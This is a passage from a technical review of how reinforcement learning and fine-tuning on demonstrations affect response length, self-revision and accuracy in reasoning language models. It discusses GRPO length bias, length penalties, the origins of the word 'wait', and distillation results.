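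(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ].

G is the number of attempts at the problem, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps any single update from moving the model too far. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token has weight Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

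If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. If two right answers have these same lengths and equal advantages, training encourages each token of the shorter one ten times as strongly. Over many updates, wrong answers should get longer and right answers shorter.

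Liu and colleagues call this a length bias, because deriving the update from the aim of maximising expected reward gives a plain sum over tokens, without the division by |oᵢ|. They also object to dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With one success in 16 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.24, about half what it is with eight successes, so the problem with one success gets about twice the weight.

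Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. Some attempts to reproduce R1-Zero therefore shared its length bias despite using a different algorithm, which makes their agreement about growing length less convincing.

To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues dropped both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics with each version. In both cases, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. It also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without harming the model's reasoning. On a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO increased accuracy and length together,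 much as in R1-Zero, and Dr. GRPO again curbed the growth in length.

Some growth in length therefore remains without the bias, and it rises along with the reward, as expected if extra attempts were turning wrong answers into right ones. The growth that disappears is mostly in wrong answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so its length curve probably includes both kinds of growth. The bias is not a reason to doubt R1-Zero's gain in accuracy.

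### A dispute about the cause

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers drive responses to grow but reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that the sum over tokens grows along with the number it is divided by. In the example above, both wrong answers have a total weight of −1 (100 × −0.01 and 1,000 × −0.001), so dividing by length doesn't simply reduce the penalty for long wrong answers.

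One explanation is that training changes how likely the model is to produce the marker that ends a response. When an attempt has a negative advantage, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including the end marker, so the model is more likely to continue the next time it reaches a similar point. A positive advantage makes the end marker more likely, so the model is more likely to stop there.

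The two explanations are easier to reconcile than Fatemi and colleagues suggest. A model would learn the stopping rule in the retry example by making the end marker less likely after wrong answers and more likely after right ones. This change happens with or without the division by length, so it can account for the growth that remains under Dr. GRPO. The division adds a distortion to the comparison between long and short attempts. Fatemi and colleagues also rely on the division when they show that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two right answers more strongly, because it brings the ratio of the two lengths into their proof. Liu and colleagues have the more direct experiment, but they removed two divisions at once, so they can't attribute the whole difference to either one.

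Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, giving every attempt a reward of −0.5. The training loss fell as responses got longer, which they take as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth in length. But in its usual configuration, PPO concentrates the penalty on the last few dozen tokens and then averages the loss over the whole response, so the loss would fall whenever responses got longer, whatever the reason. The experiment is more useful as a warning that responses can keep getting longer without the model solving anything.

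Training with GRPO on four problems the model failed to solve had the opposite effect. When every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty is left. The model's outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur less of the penalty. The model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had learned to reason by imitating R1's long traces, but this did not keep its answers long once the training signal favoured short ones.

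Another experiment isolates the role of wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly had a model attempt Countdown problems, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and trained it to imitate only its correct attempts. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correct responses stayed roughly the same length. When the researchers also trained the model away from its wrong attempts, correct responses became slightly longer and wrong ones much longer, as they did under GRPO.

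Samineni and colleagues conclude that longer responses are a side effect of giving every token in an attempt equal credit, scaled by the attempt's length. But learning from failures also clearly improved their larger model's accuracy, even though it produced long-winded wrong answers. That model reached 53.6 percent by imitating only its successes, 65.9 percent when it also learned from its failures, and 71.4 percent under GRPO. A model a third of the size did best by imitating only successes. Training only on successes, like training on finished demonstrations, never teaches the model that it should not have stopped at a wrong answer.

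### The same bias can make answers shorter

Division by length doesn't always lengthen responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with GSPO, a later algorithm that limits updates for whole attempts instead of single tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, and changed only the objective between runs. Responses got longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

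GRPO and GSPO both divide by length. In GRPO, the right and wrong attempts at a problem have equal total weight. With four right attempts out of 16, for example, the advantages total about 6.9 in size for the right attempts (4 × 1.73) and for the wrong ones (12 × 0.58). GSPO's limit can drop entire attempts from an update, and with commonly used settings it drops more wrong attempts than right ones. The right attempts then outweigh the wrong ones, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

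Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled the bias by multiplying each attempt's contribution by its length. A seven-billion-parameter text model's average response grew from 2,611 tokens under GSPO to 3,940, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8 to 14.7 percent. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the average grew from 6,757 tokens to 11,014, and the score rose from 76.7 to 83.6 percent. Liu, Chen and colleagues had removed a length bias and got shorter wrong answers, but this correction made responses longer and more accurate. The direction of the change in length depends on whether right or wrong attempts dominate the updates. The bias may also explain why Tang and colleagues saw so little growth under GSPO in their tests for *Ring-Zero*.

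The choice of problems also affects response length. The image model's responses collapsed in length when it trained only on a mixed set of science, chart and diagram questions. After Liu, Yin and colleagues added 17,000 mathematics problems that call for more complex reasoning, responses grew under the same GSPO objective. They attribute this growth to the reward, which leads a model to lengthen its answers if longer ones are more often correct. A model trained mostly on problems it can solve in a few lines may therefore learn to give short answers.

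### Rewards that pay or charge for length

Response length was already affecting results before developers trained models on checkable answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the increase in reward during preference tuning came from longer responses. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models that had only been through SFT. The paper traced this mainly to the reward models, which had learned to prefer length from the preference data. This counts against the simplest form of the short-data explanation, since judgements of single replies were pushing models to write more. But the extra length wasn't evidence that models were checking more, because a reward for length also rewards padding.

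Developers now often do the reverse and charge for length. Liu, Yin and colleagues added a term to their reward for a response of n tokens,

min{0, 0.3 × (L − B − n)/B},

where L is the token limit and B is a buffer just below it. For text models the limit was 32,768 tokens and the buffer 4,096. A response could therefore run to 28,672 tokens without charge, lost 0.15 at 30,720 and lost 0.3 at the limit. A correct answer was worth 1.

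The retry example shows how much the details of such a penalty matter. The retry raised the expected reward by about 0.31. If it takes 512 tokens and falls inside the text models' buffer, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.04, so the retry is still well worth making. The image model's whole buffer was only 512 tokens long, so the same retry there would lower the reward by 0.3, nearly all of its expected gain. In both cases, a retry that ends before the buffer starts has no penalty.

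A hard limit on length penalizes long reasoning too, and Tang and colleagues used this to explain their model's wild guess about triangles. A developer can also discount the reward for every token that comes before it. At a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, 1,000 more tokens of reasoning reduce the value of a correct answer by about 10 percent. According to Fatemi and colleagues, developers commonly set the factor to 1, which removes this penalty.

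A reward for the final answer can shorten responses even without an explicit penalty for length. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train two distilled versions of R1 on eight mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer in the required format scored −0.5, and a response with no answer in that format scored −1. Across four tests, the smaller model's average response fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and the larger model's from 5,249 to 3,149.

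Average accuracy rose slightly for both models because a large gain on multiple-choice science questions outweighed losses of between one and just over three percentage points on each of the three mathematics tests. So most of the text they had stopped writing was unnecessary, but perhaps not all of it. Fatemi and colleagues also note that correct answers tend to be much shorter than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the smaller model used 3,518 tokens on average when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. This doesn't show that brevity makes answers more accurate, since hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes.

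Training with rewards on eight problems cut the length of these models' responses by 40 percent or more, with no new demonstrations. Where a reward-trained model stops may therefore depend more on its most recent rewards than on how long people spent writing its first examples. Lengthening responses may be harder than shortening them. A model that reasons at length will sometimes finish early by chance, and the reward can reinforce the short attempts that succeed. A model that has learned only from short traces, like the Llama version that barely improved under reward in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, may almost never produce a long, self-correcting attempt for the reward to reinforce.

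## Where did the habit of revising come from?

Reward can strengthen a self-correcting attempt only after the model has written one, so earlier training must already lead the model to write some. This is the main objection to using reward-trained models as evidence against the short-data explanation. On this view, reward only makes a model do more often what it already learned in pretraining.

If that is right, DeepSeek-R1-Zero does not show that reward alone can produce revising. But the objection also weakens the short-data explanation. A base model is trained on trillions of tokens before it is trained on any paid examples, so "minute-scale seed data" poorly describes what the model started from.

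Much of the evidence mixes up three things: how often a model writes a word such as "wait", how often it revises (goes back to a step and changes it), and how often it gets the answer right. Each can change without the others. Researchers most often count the word, because a simple text search finds it.

### Where "wait" comes from

The most thorough history of models' use of the word "wait" is *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Kou and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to openly released models at different stages of training and counted how often the word appeared. They treated fewer than one use per 20,000 tokens as near absence.

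Their main test covers 18 zero-RL runs from nine base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Other phrases such as "hmm" or "let me check" did not take its place. But 13 of 14 models whose developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces began using the word, although their base models had lacked it too. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

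| Model | Training step | MATH-500 score | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, same base | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
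| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seeded with "Wait," | GRPO after fine-tuning | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The models in the first two rows started from the same base model. Its two starting scores differ because the prompts differed. After training, both models solved about nine problems in ten. One wrote "wait" about three times per 1,000 tokens, and the other wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens, so the word isn't necessary for a high score on this test.

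OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could see when the word appeared. It was nearly absent throughout the main stage of pretraining and became about a hundred times more common during mid-training, when the developers added thinking traces to the data. In a blind check of 27 occurrences from each stage, annotators judged that 2 from the main stage and 15 from mid-training were reflective, meaning that the model was having second thoughts.

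The exception among the zero-RL runs is General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B-Base. The base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it more than a hundred times as often, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base, since Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. But that can't fully explain the increase, because Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run from the same base ended at only 0.03 uses per 1,000 tokens. The General-Reasoner recipe on a larger Qwen3 base ended at 0.04, so the increase in this case seems to have depended on both the base and the recipe.

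These comparisons show at which stage of training the word "wait" appeared, but not which documents it came from. The models also differ in data and training recipe, not only in their use of the word. All of them have at most 32 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics in English. Tang and colleagues reported self-checking in their trillion-parameter zero-RL model but, as Kou and colleagues point out, did not report how often the base model already wrote markers such as "wait".

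### What reward does to a word the model already uses

OLMo-3 and MiMo both used "wait" before zero-RL, which made the word more common. In OLMo-3 it peaked at 17 uses per 1,000 tokens before falling back. The final model's rate also depends heavily on sampling settings. At a lower temperature, which makes a model favour the most likely next words, it wrote "wait" about once every 13 tokens, almost certainly too often for each use to mark a new doubt. At that setting, 29 percent of its responses reached the length limit.

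Training didn't always make the word more common, though. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, the word ended at 0.81 times its starting rate, compared with 1.58 times in the released run at the same point. With a small KL penalty, the result fell between their criteria for growth and no growth.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model copied the habit immediately. They expected reward to amplify it, but after 400 steps of GRPO the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had nearly doubled.

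The word "wait" may have disappeared because almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the token limit and received no reward. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a higher limit, and the word disappeared again. In a parallel run, they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead, and about 12 percent of it survived. Reward can therefore remove a habit that fine-tuning has only just installed. However, the planted traces were short, finished solutions that used "wait" only to open sentences. The model had learned the word without learning to revise, so the reward may have removed only a stylistic opener.

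The word "wait" is more closely tied to errors in OLMo-3. For each problem, Kou and colleagues prepared a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before zero-RL, "wait" appeared after 47.1 percent of the faulty versions and 19.9 percent of the correct ones. After zero-RL, those rates rose to 73.7 and 25.4 percent.

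Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became routine. In the retry example, the benefit of trying again depended on how much more often the model retried wrong answers than right ones. The comparable gap here grew from 27 to 48 percentage points. The test covers only simple arithmetic slips that the researchers inserted, and it doesn't show that the model went on to fix them.

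A monitor that flags "wait" as a sign of trouble would need to be recalibrated for each version of a model. In one OLMo-3 solution, the trained model used the word 36 times, compared with 10 in the base model's solution to the same problem. One of those 36 uses, "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", restates a value that was already correct.

### Counting revisions is harder than counting words

Many studies measure revision by having another language model label the text. Kou and colleagues compared this method with human labeling on 60 sentences, some from the OLMo-3 base and some from late in its zero-RL training. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence without knowing which checkpoint it came from. By their labels, weighted to represent the full text, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3 percent in the base model to 15.9 percent late in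 training.

The main automated judge showed a fall in revisions from 26.0 to 12.9 percent, but it had reversed the trend by labelling far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second judge showed a rise from 1.5 to 12.9 percent, close to the human labels. Both judges agreed moderately well with the panel on individual sentences, so that level of agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge gets the direction of change right.

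The human labels are also the most direct evidence that reward increased the revising itself in this model, though the sample is small and the interval around the later figure runs from 4.4 to 36.0 percent. Kou and colleagues also inserted "Wait," after a correct step to test whether the model would revise it. They call the result inconclusive because neither the automated judge nor a rule for spotting changed values proved reliable.

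### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

A model can revise without writing "wait". The Qwen2.5 base models almost never use the word, yet *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen-2.5-3B often checked its work and abandoned failing approaches before any reward training. Llama-3.2-3B, a base model of about the same size, rarely did.

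They trained both with PPO for 250 steps on Countdown, the number puzzle that Samineni and colleagues also used. Both models started at a similarly low level. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 percent accuracy, while Llama reached about 30 percent. Early in training, Qwen commented on its attempts, writing for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it largely stopped commenting and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. Counting reflective phrases would have made it look as though Qwen was checking less.

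Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the initial habits caused the difference by fine-tuning the models on small sets of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that used chosen combinations of four behaviours: verification, backtracking, splitting the problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Llama models fine-tuned on examples with backtracking then improved greatly during reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

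The controls matter more for the short-data explanation. One left the reasoning empty, and another filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the full examples. Llama reached only about 30 to 35 percent with either, roughly the same as without any preparation. When the examples contained real backtracking but only wrong answers, Llama did as well as it had with correct ones. In this experiment, the gain came from examples of a solver noticing a dead end and trying something else, not from the length or correctness of the demonstrations.

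One result does favour the short-data explanation. After Qwen imitated examples with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the behaviours it had learned in pretraining, and reinforcement learning did not restore them. So demonstrations that leave out the reasoning can suppress a habit the base model already had. The examples were artificial rather than written by people in a hurry, but the explanation predicts this kind of effect.

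The planted "Wait," vanished in Kou and colleagues' experiment while backtracking survived here, most likely because backtracking helped Llama solve more puzzles and the "Wait," did nothing for Qwen2.5-Math. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments used different models, tasks and algorithms. Gandhi and colleagues measured the four behaviours with an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, so those counts are open to the errors described above, but the differences in Countdown scores don't depend on the judge.

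### Can a model correct errors before any fine-tuning?

For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI looked for revision during pretraining. They tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem in the six sets they built, which covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, came with reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the cue "Wait,". The faulty reasoning came from either another model or the checkpoint's own failed attempt.

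The model recovered at least once from errors from another source in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and from its own errors in 154. Early in training, after 198 billion tokens of pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued one puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its count to eight.

A single recovery is very weak evidence because some of the sets contain thousands of problems, but the trend is more persuasive. Across the six sets, accuracy on errors from another source had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of pretraining compute. For the model's own errors, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. Those problems were harder by design because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. On one of the code sets, checkpoints began to point out their own mistakes well before they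 could fix them.

The cue also supplied the word "wait", so this experiment can't tell us how often the model would have stopped to reconsider by itself. To see what the cue did, Essential AI compared it with two alternatives on a set of school mathematics problems: no cue at all, and the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain cue closely followed

e × A + (1 − e) × B,

where e is the share of responses that openly acknowledged an error, A is accuracy after the explicit admission, and B is the share that the model solved with no cue and without mentioning an error. Once the model acknowledged a mistake, it did about as well as if the prompt had pointed it out. On these problems the main difficulty was noticing that something was wrong. The match could partly reflect easier problems, on which errors are both easier to notice and easier to fix.

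Essential AI also counts any correct answer after faulty reasoning as reflection, even if the response never mentions the fault. This would include a response in which the model ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Responses that explicitly name an error are better evidence of reflection. An automated classifier identified these responses. Compared with human labels, at least 95 percent of its detections were correct, but it missed 25 to 40 percent of the responses that named an error, so it probably understated how often the model reflected.

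Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its reasoning unprompted in 0.6 percent of cases on MATH-500. They then gave it reasoning from a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, cut off just before that version had written "wait". The base model reconsidered in 18.6 percent of these cases, while the fine-tuned version almost always did. Part of the increase may be mimicry, because the borrowed text was in an informal style in which "wait" is common.

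However, Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model's internal activations differed clearly between points that led to reflection and points that did not. They used the average difference to define a direction in the model's activations. Shifting activations in that direction made models reflect more and raised accuracy by up to 12 percent on some tests, while shifting them the opposite way shortened responses by more than 32 percent with little loss of accuracy. This required no further training, which suggests that the base model already had some ability to reconsider but seldom used it.

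### Text by people and text by models

"Revision already present in pretraining" can refer to two very different kinds of text. One is human writing in which somebody notices a mistake. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, which suggests that a model can still learn something from such rare examples.

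The other kind is reasoning that models wrote, and in these cases none of it is short. OLMo-3, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B were all trained on reasoning data before any fine-tuning or reward training, and their base models write "wait" four to five times per 1,000 tokens, roughly 30 times as often as OLMo-2. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested also use it, once or twice per 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero started, was trained on text that included answers by OpenAI's models, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found that it already showed self-reflection before reward training.

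Gandhi and colleagues' last experiment falls between the two kinds. They selected web pages that contained the four behaviours, had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite each one as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then did about as well as Qwen during reinforcement learning. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten text from pages with little sign of the behaviours, improved only slightly. Both versions were trained on the same format, so the behaviours made the difference. But because a model had rewritten the human pages as neat trains of thought, the experiment can't establish that Llama would have learned as much from the original pages.

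A base model that learned to revise from other models' reasoning traces is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can overcome short human examples. Those traces also don't explain where the habit first came from, because an earlier model had to learn to write them. A base model that learned to revise from ordinary web pages is a fairer test, but its habit is much weaker before that training starts.

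Fine-tuning can also remove that weak habit. After supervised fine-tuning, the OLMo-2 chat model no longer wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' samples, and it did not start again after preference tuning or a final round of RLVR. Its accuracy rose from 4.1 to 25.9 percent with fine-tuning and then to 37.5 percent. This is what one would expect if finished demonstrations taught a model to present finished work, but the evidence covers only the use of the word "wait".

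### Does reward add ability or concentrate it?

Researchers also disagree about the gain in accuracy. Some think that reward sharpens a model, making it more likely to produce solutions that the base could already reach now and then. Others think that it can extend the set of problems the model can solve at all. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

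pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model might solve one problem 30 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from about 15 to 45 percent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one. The trained model is much more useful, but it solves a narrower range of problems.

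GRPO could easily produce this outcome. If the model solves the harder problem in 0.5 percent of attempts, only about 8 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer, so the model can rarely learn from that problem. Meanwhile, every update on easier problems can shift the model away from the unusual approach that the harder one needs.

Kou and colleagues cite Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) for the finding that training with verifiable rewards narrows the base model's range of outputs. Other studies they cite support this. Some found that reward amplifies a base model's habits even when the reward doesn't track correct answers, and others matched the results of reward training by sampling from the base model more cleverly.

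The main reply is that a long enough training run can expand what a model is able to solve, as Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025). The arithmetic above makes this plausible, because if the harder problem came up a hundred times, about eight groups would contain a success to reinforce. Longer training may not always help, though, since the range of problems solved soon stopped growing in Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter run. Controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2026) may reconcile these findings. Kou and colleagues summarise the experiments as showing that what reward can extend depends on what the model was trained on in pretraining and mid-training.

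Pass@k is also a poor measure of reasoning when k is large and answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of producing the right one within 1,024 tries. A base model's success at high k may therefore include lucky guesses, and showing that the model could already reason requires checking the working as well as the answer.

Even if reward only sharpens what the base model can already do, it can still end the habit of one-shot answering. Pass@k relies on a grader to pick out the correct attempt, but a user who asks once has no grader, so a model that checks and retries within one response has to choose which answer to keep. The short-data explanation is about what models usually do, and a base model that reconsiders in 0.6 percent of its responses will seem to its users never to reconsider. If reward makes the same model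 reconsider routinely, its habit has changed, whether or not it can solve problems it couldn't before.

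## What do longer demonstrations do on their own?

Demonstrations alone can determine whether a model answers in one go. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of JetBrains' model Mellum 2, fine-tuned from the same checkpoint and data mix. For one version, the developers removed any reasoning from the examples, and it answers directly. For the other, they kept the reasoning and dropped conversations that had none, and it reasons before it answers. The two versions also differ in their chat templates and in which conversation turns they learned from, but neither had yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

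Results like this are the best support for the short-data explanation. They show that demonstrations influence whether a model answers in one shot, but they don't show that the time people spent on those demonstrations has an effect.

### Models that only imitated long traces

After training R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 supervised examples it had collected for R1. This is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's output. DeepSeek did not train the smaller models with reinforcement learning afterwards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens, the coding examples 7,436, and general requests 1,420. Examples for greetings such as "hello" included no reasoning.

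The smaller models learned to reason at length and to adjust the length to the problem. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured about 1,800 tokens per response from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen version on MATH-500 and about 8,400 on the harder AIME 2024. The eight-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 65.1 percent over five mathematics tests, compared with 7.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model of that size.

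Much smaller sets can have a similar effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had a Google reasoning model solve them, and selected 1,000 that were difficult and varied. The reasoning averaged about 4,700 tokens per question. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions.

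| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per response on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | – | 16.5% or 26.7% | 79.4% or 84.0% | – |
| s1, same model after | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 6,984 |
| LIMO, same model after | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 800,000 | 52.1% | 90.8% | 8,375 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | about 800,000 | 53.3% | 89.0% | 10,660 |

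The first row has two scores because the two groups tested the model differently. Muennighoff and colleagues list two AIME 2024 scores for a distilled model the same size as s1, 72.6 percent in one table and 58.3 percent in another, so it's unclear how much the other 799,000 examples helped.

These scores were impressive in early 2025 but no longer are. Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model reached 89 percent on the same test in 2026, although it is about 30 times the size of s1. But *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) still treats fine-tuning on a large reasoning model's traces as a competitive way to train smaller models without reinforcement learning.

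### Is it the length that helps?

Two comparisons keep the questions fixed and change only the solutions. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced all 1,000 traces with ones from R1. The score rose from 50.0 to 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, which is two more problems out of 30, and from 26.7 to 50.0 percent on AIME 2025.

Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five quality levels. Level 1 solutions listed basic steps and rarely checked anything, while level 5 solutions explained each step and checked the work thoroughly. The model trained on level 1 wrote 230 tokens per response, and the one trained on level 5 wrote 5,290. From level 3 upwards, "wait" was among the ten most frequent keywords in the responses. The level 5 model scored about 15 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than the level 1 model.

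A short-data explanation predicts this pattern, but length and quality rose together for most of the range. Where the two diverged, quality mattered more. The model trained on level 3 wrote slightly longer responses than the one trained on level 4 (4,956 tokens against 4,727) but was less accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues also chose the 1,000 longest traces from their pool. This improved answers to science questions but did worse overall than choosing for difficulty, variety and quality together.

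Demonstrations can also make a model worse. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions from the public NuminaMath collection, its average score on ten tests fell from 49.9 to 32.3 percent. They attribute the drop to the quality of the reasoning in the collection. Similarly, Gandhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen on examples with the reasoning left out made it worse at something it could already do.

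The effect of good traces also depends on the model trained on them. After training on the 817 LIMO examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1 percent on AIME 2024, but an older Qwen model of the same size scored only 10.0 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to better mathematics and code in the newer model's pretraining. Both they and Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that a few hundred traces bring out reasoning that pretraining had already made possible. If so, small sets of demonstrations mostly select among behaviors the model has already learned, and the measured effect of longer demonstrations always depends partly on the pretraining data.

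### Shorter examples that made reasoning longer

One of the s1 experiments separates the effect of a demonstration's length from the effect of its ending. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one version of the model with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example, which fit every example in full, and another with a limit of 4,096, which cut off the end of 74 percent of them. On AIME 2024, the version trained on the shortened examples reasoned for an average of 20,721 tokens, about three times as long as the other version's 6,984. It was also less accurate, scoring 30 percent compared with 50 percent.

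Muennighoff and colleagues explain that training examples cut off mid-reasoning gave the model no practice in moving on to an answer, so it was less likely to start answering at any point.

Bai and colleagues' short chat examples, by contrast, were complete, and models trained on them wrote less. A model whose training examples rarely include an ending may write responses far longer than any of those examples. This may still affect newer models, since *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* notes that developers typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

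### How often does a second look change the answer?

Longer responses are evidence of revision only if the later text changes something. To check whether it does, Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. Another language model marked each line that stated a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with about 94 percent of the marks in a sample. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

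More than 90 percent of reflections kept the previous answer or gave another correct version of it. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Models also reflected more on easier problems, where they needed it less. An updated version of R1 stated an answer 6.3 times per response on MATH-500, but only 3.7 times on the harder AIME 2024.

The raw gain from reflection is small for every model, but a model with few wrong answers has little to correct. The last column of this table therefore divides the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong.

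| Model | Main training, as Kang and colleagues class it | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reward | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | Reward | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reward | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reward | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
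| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
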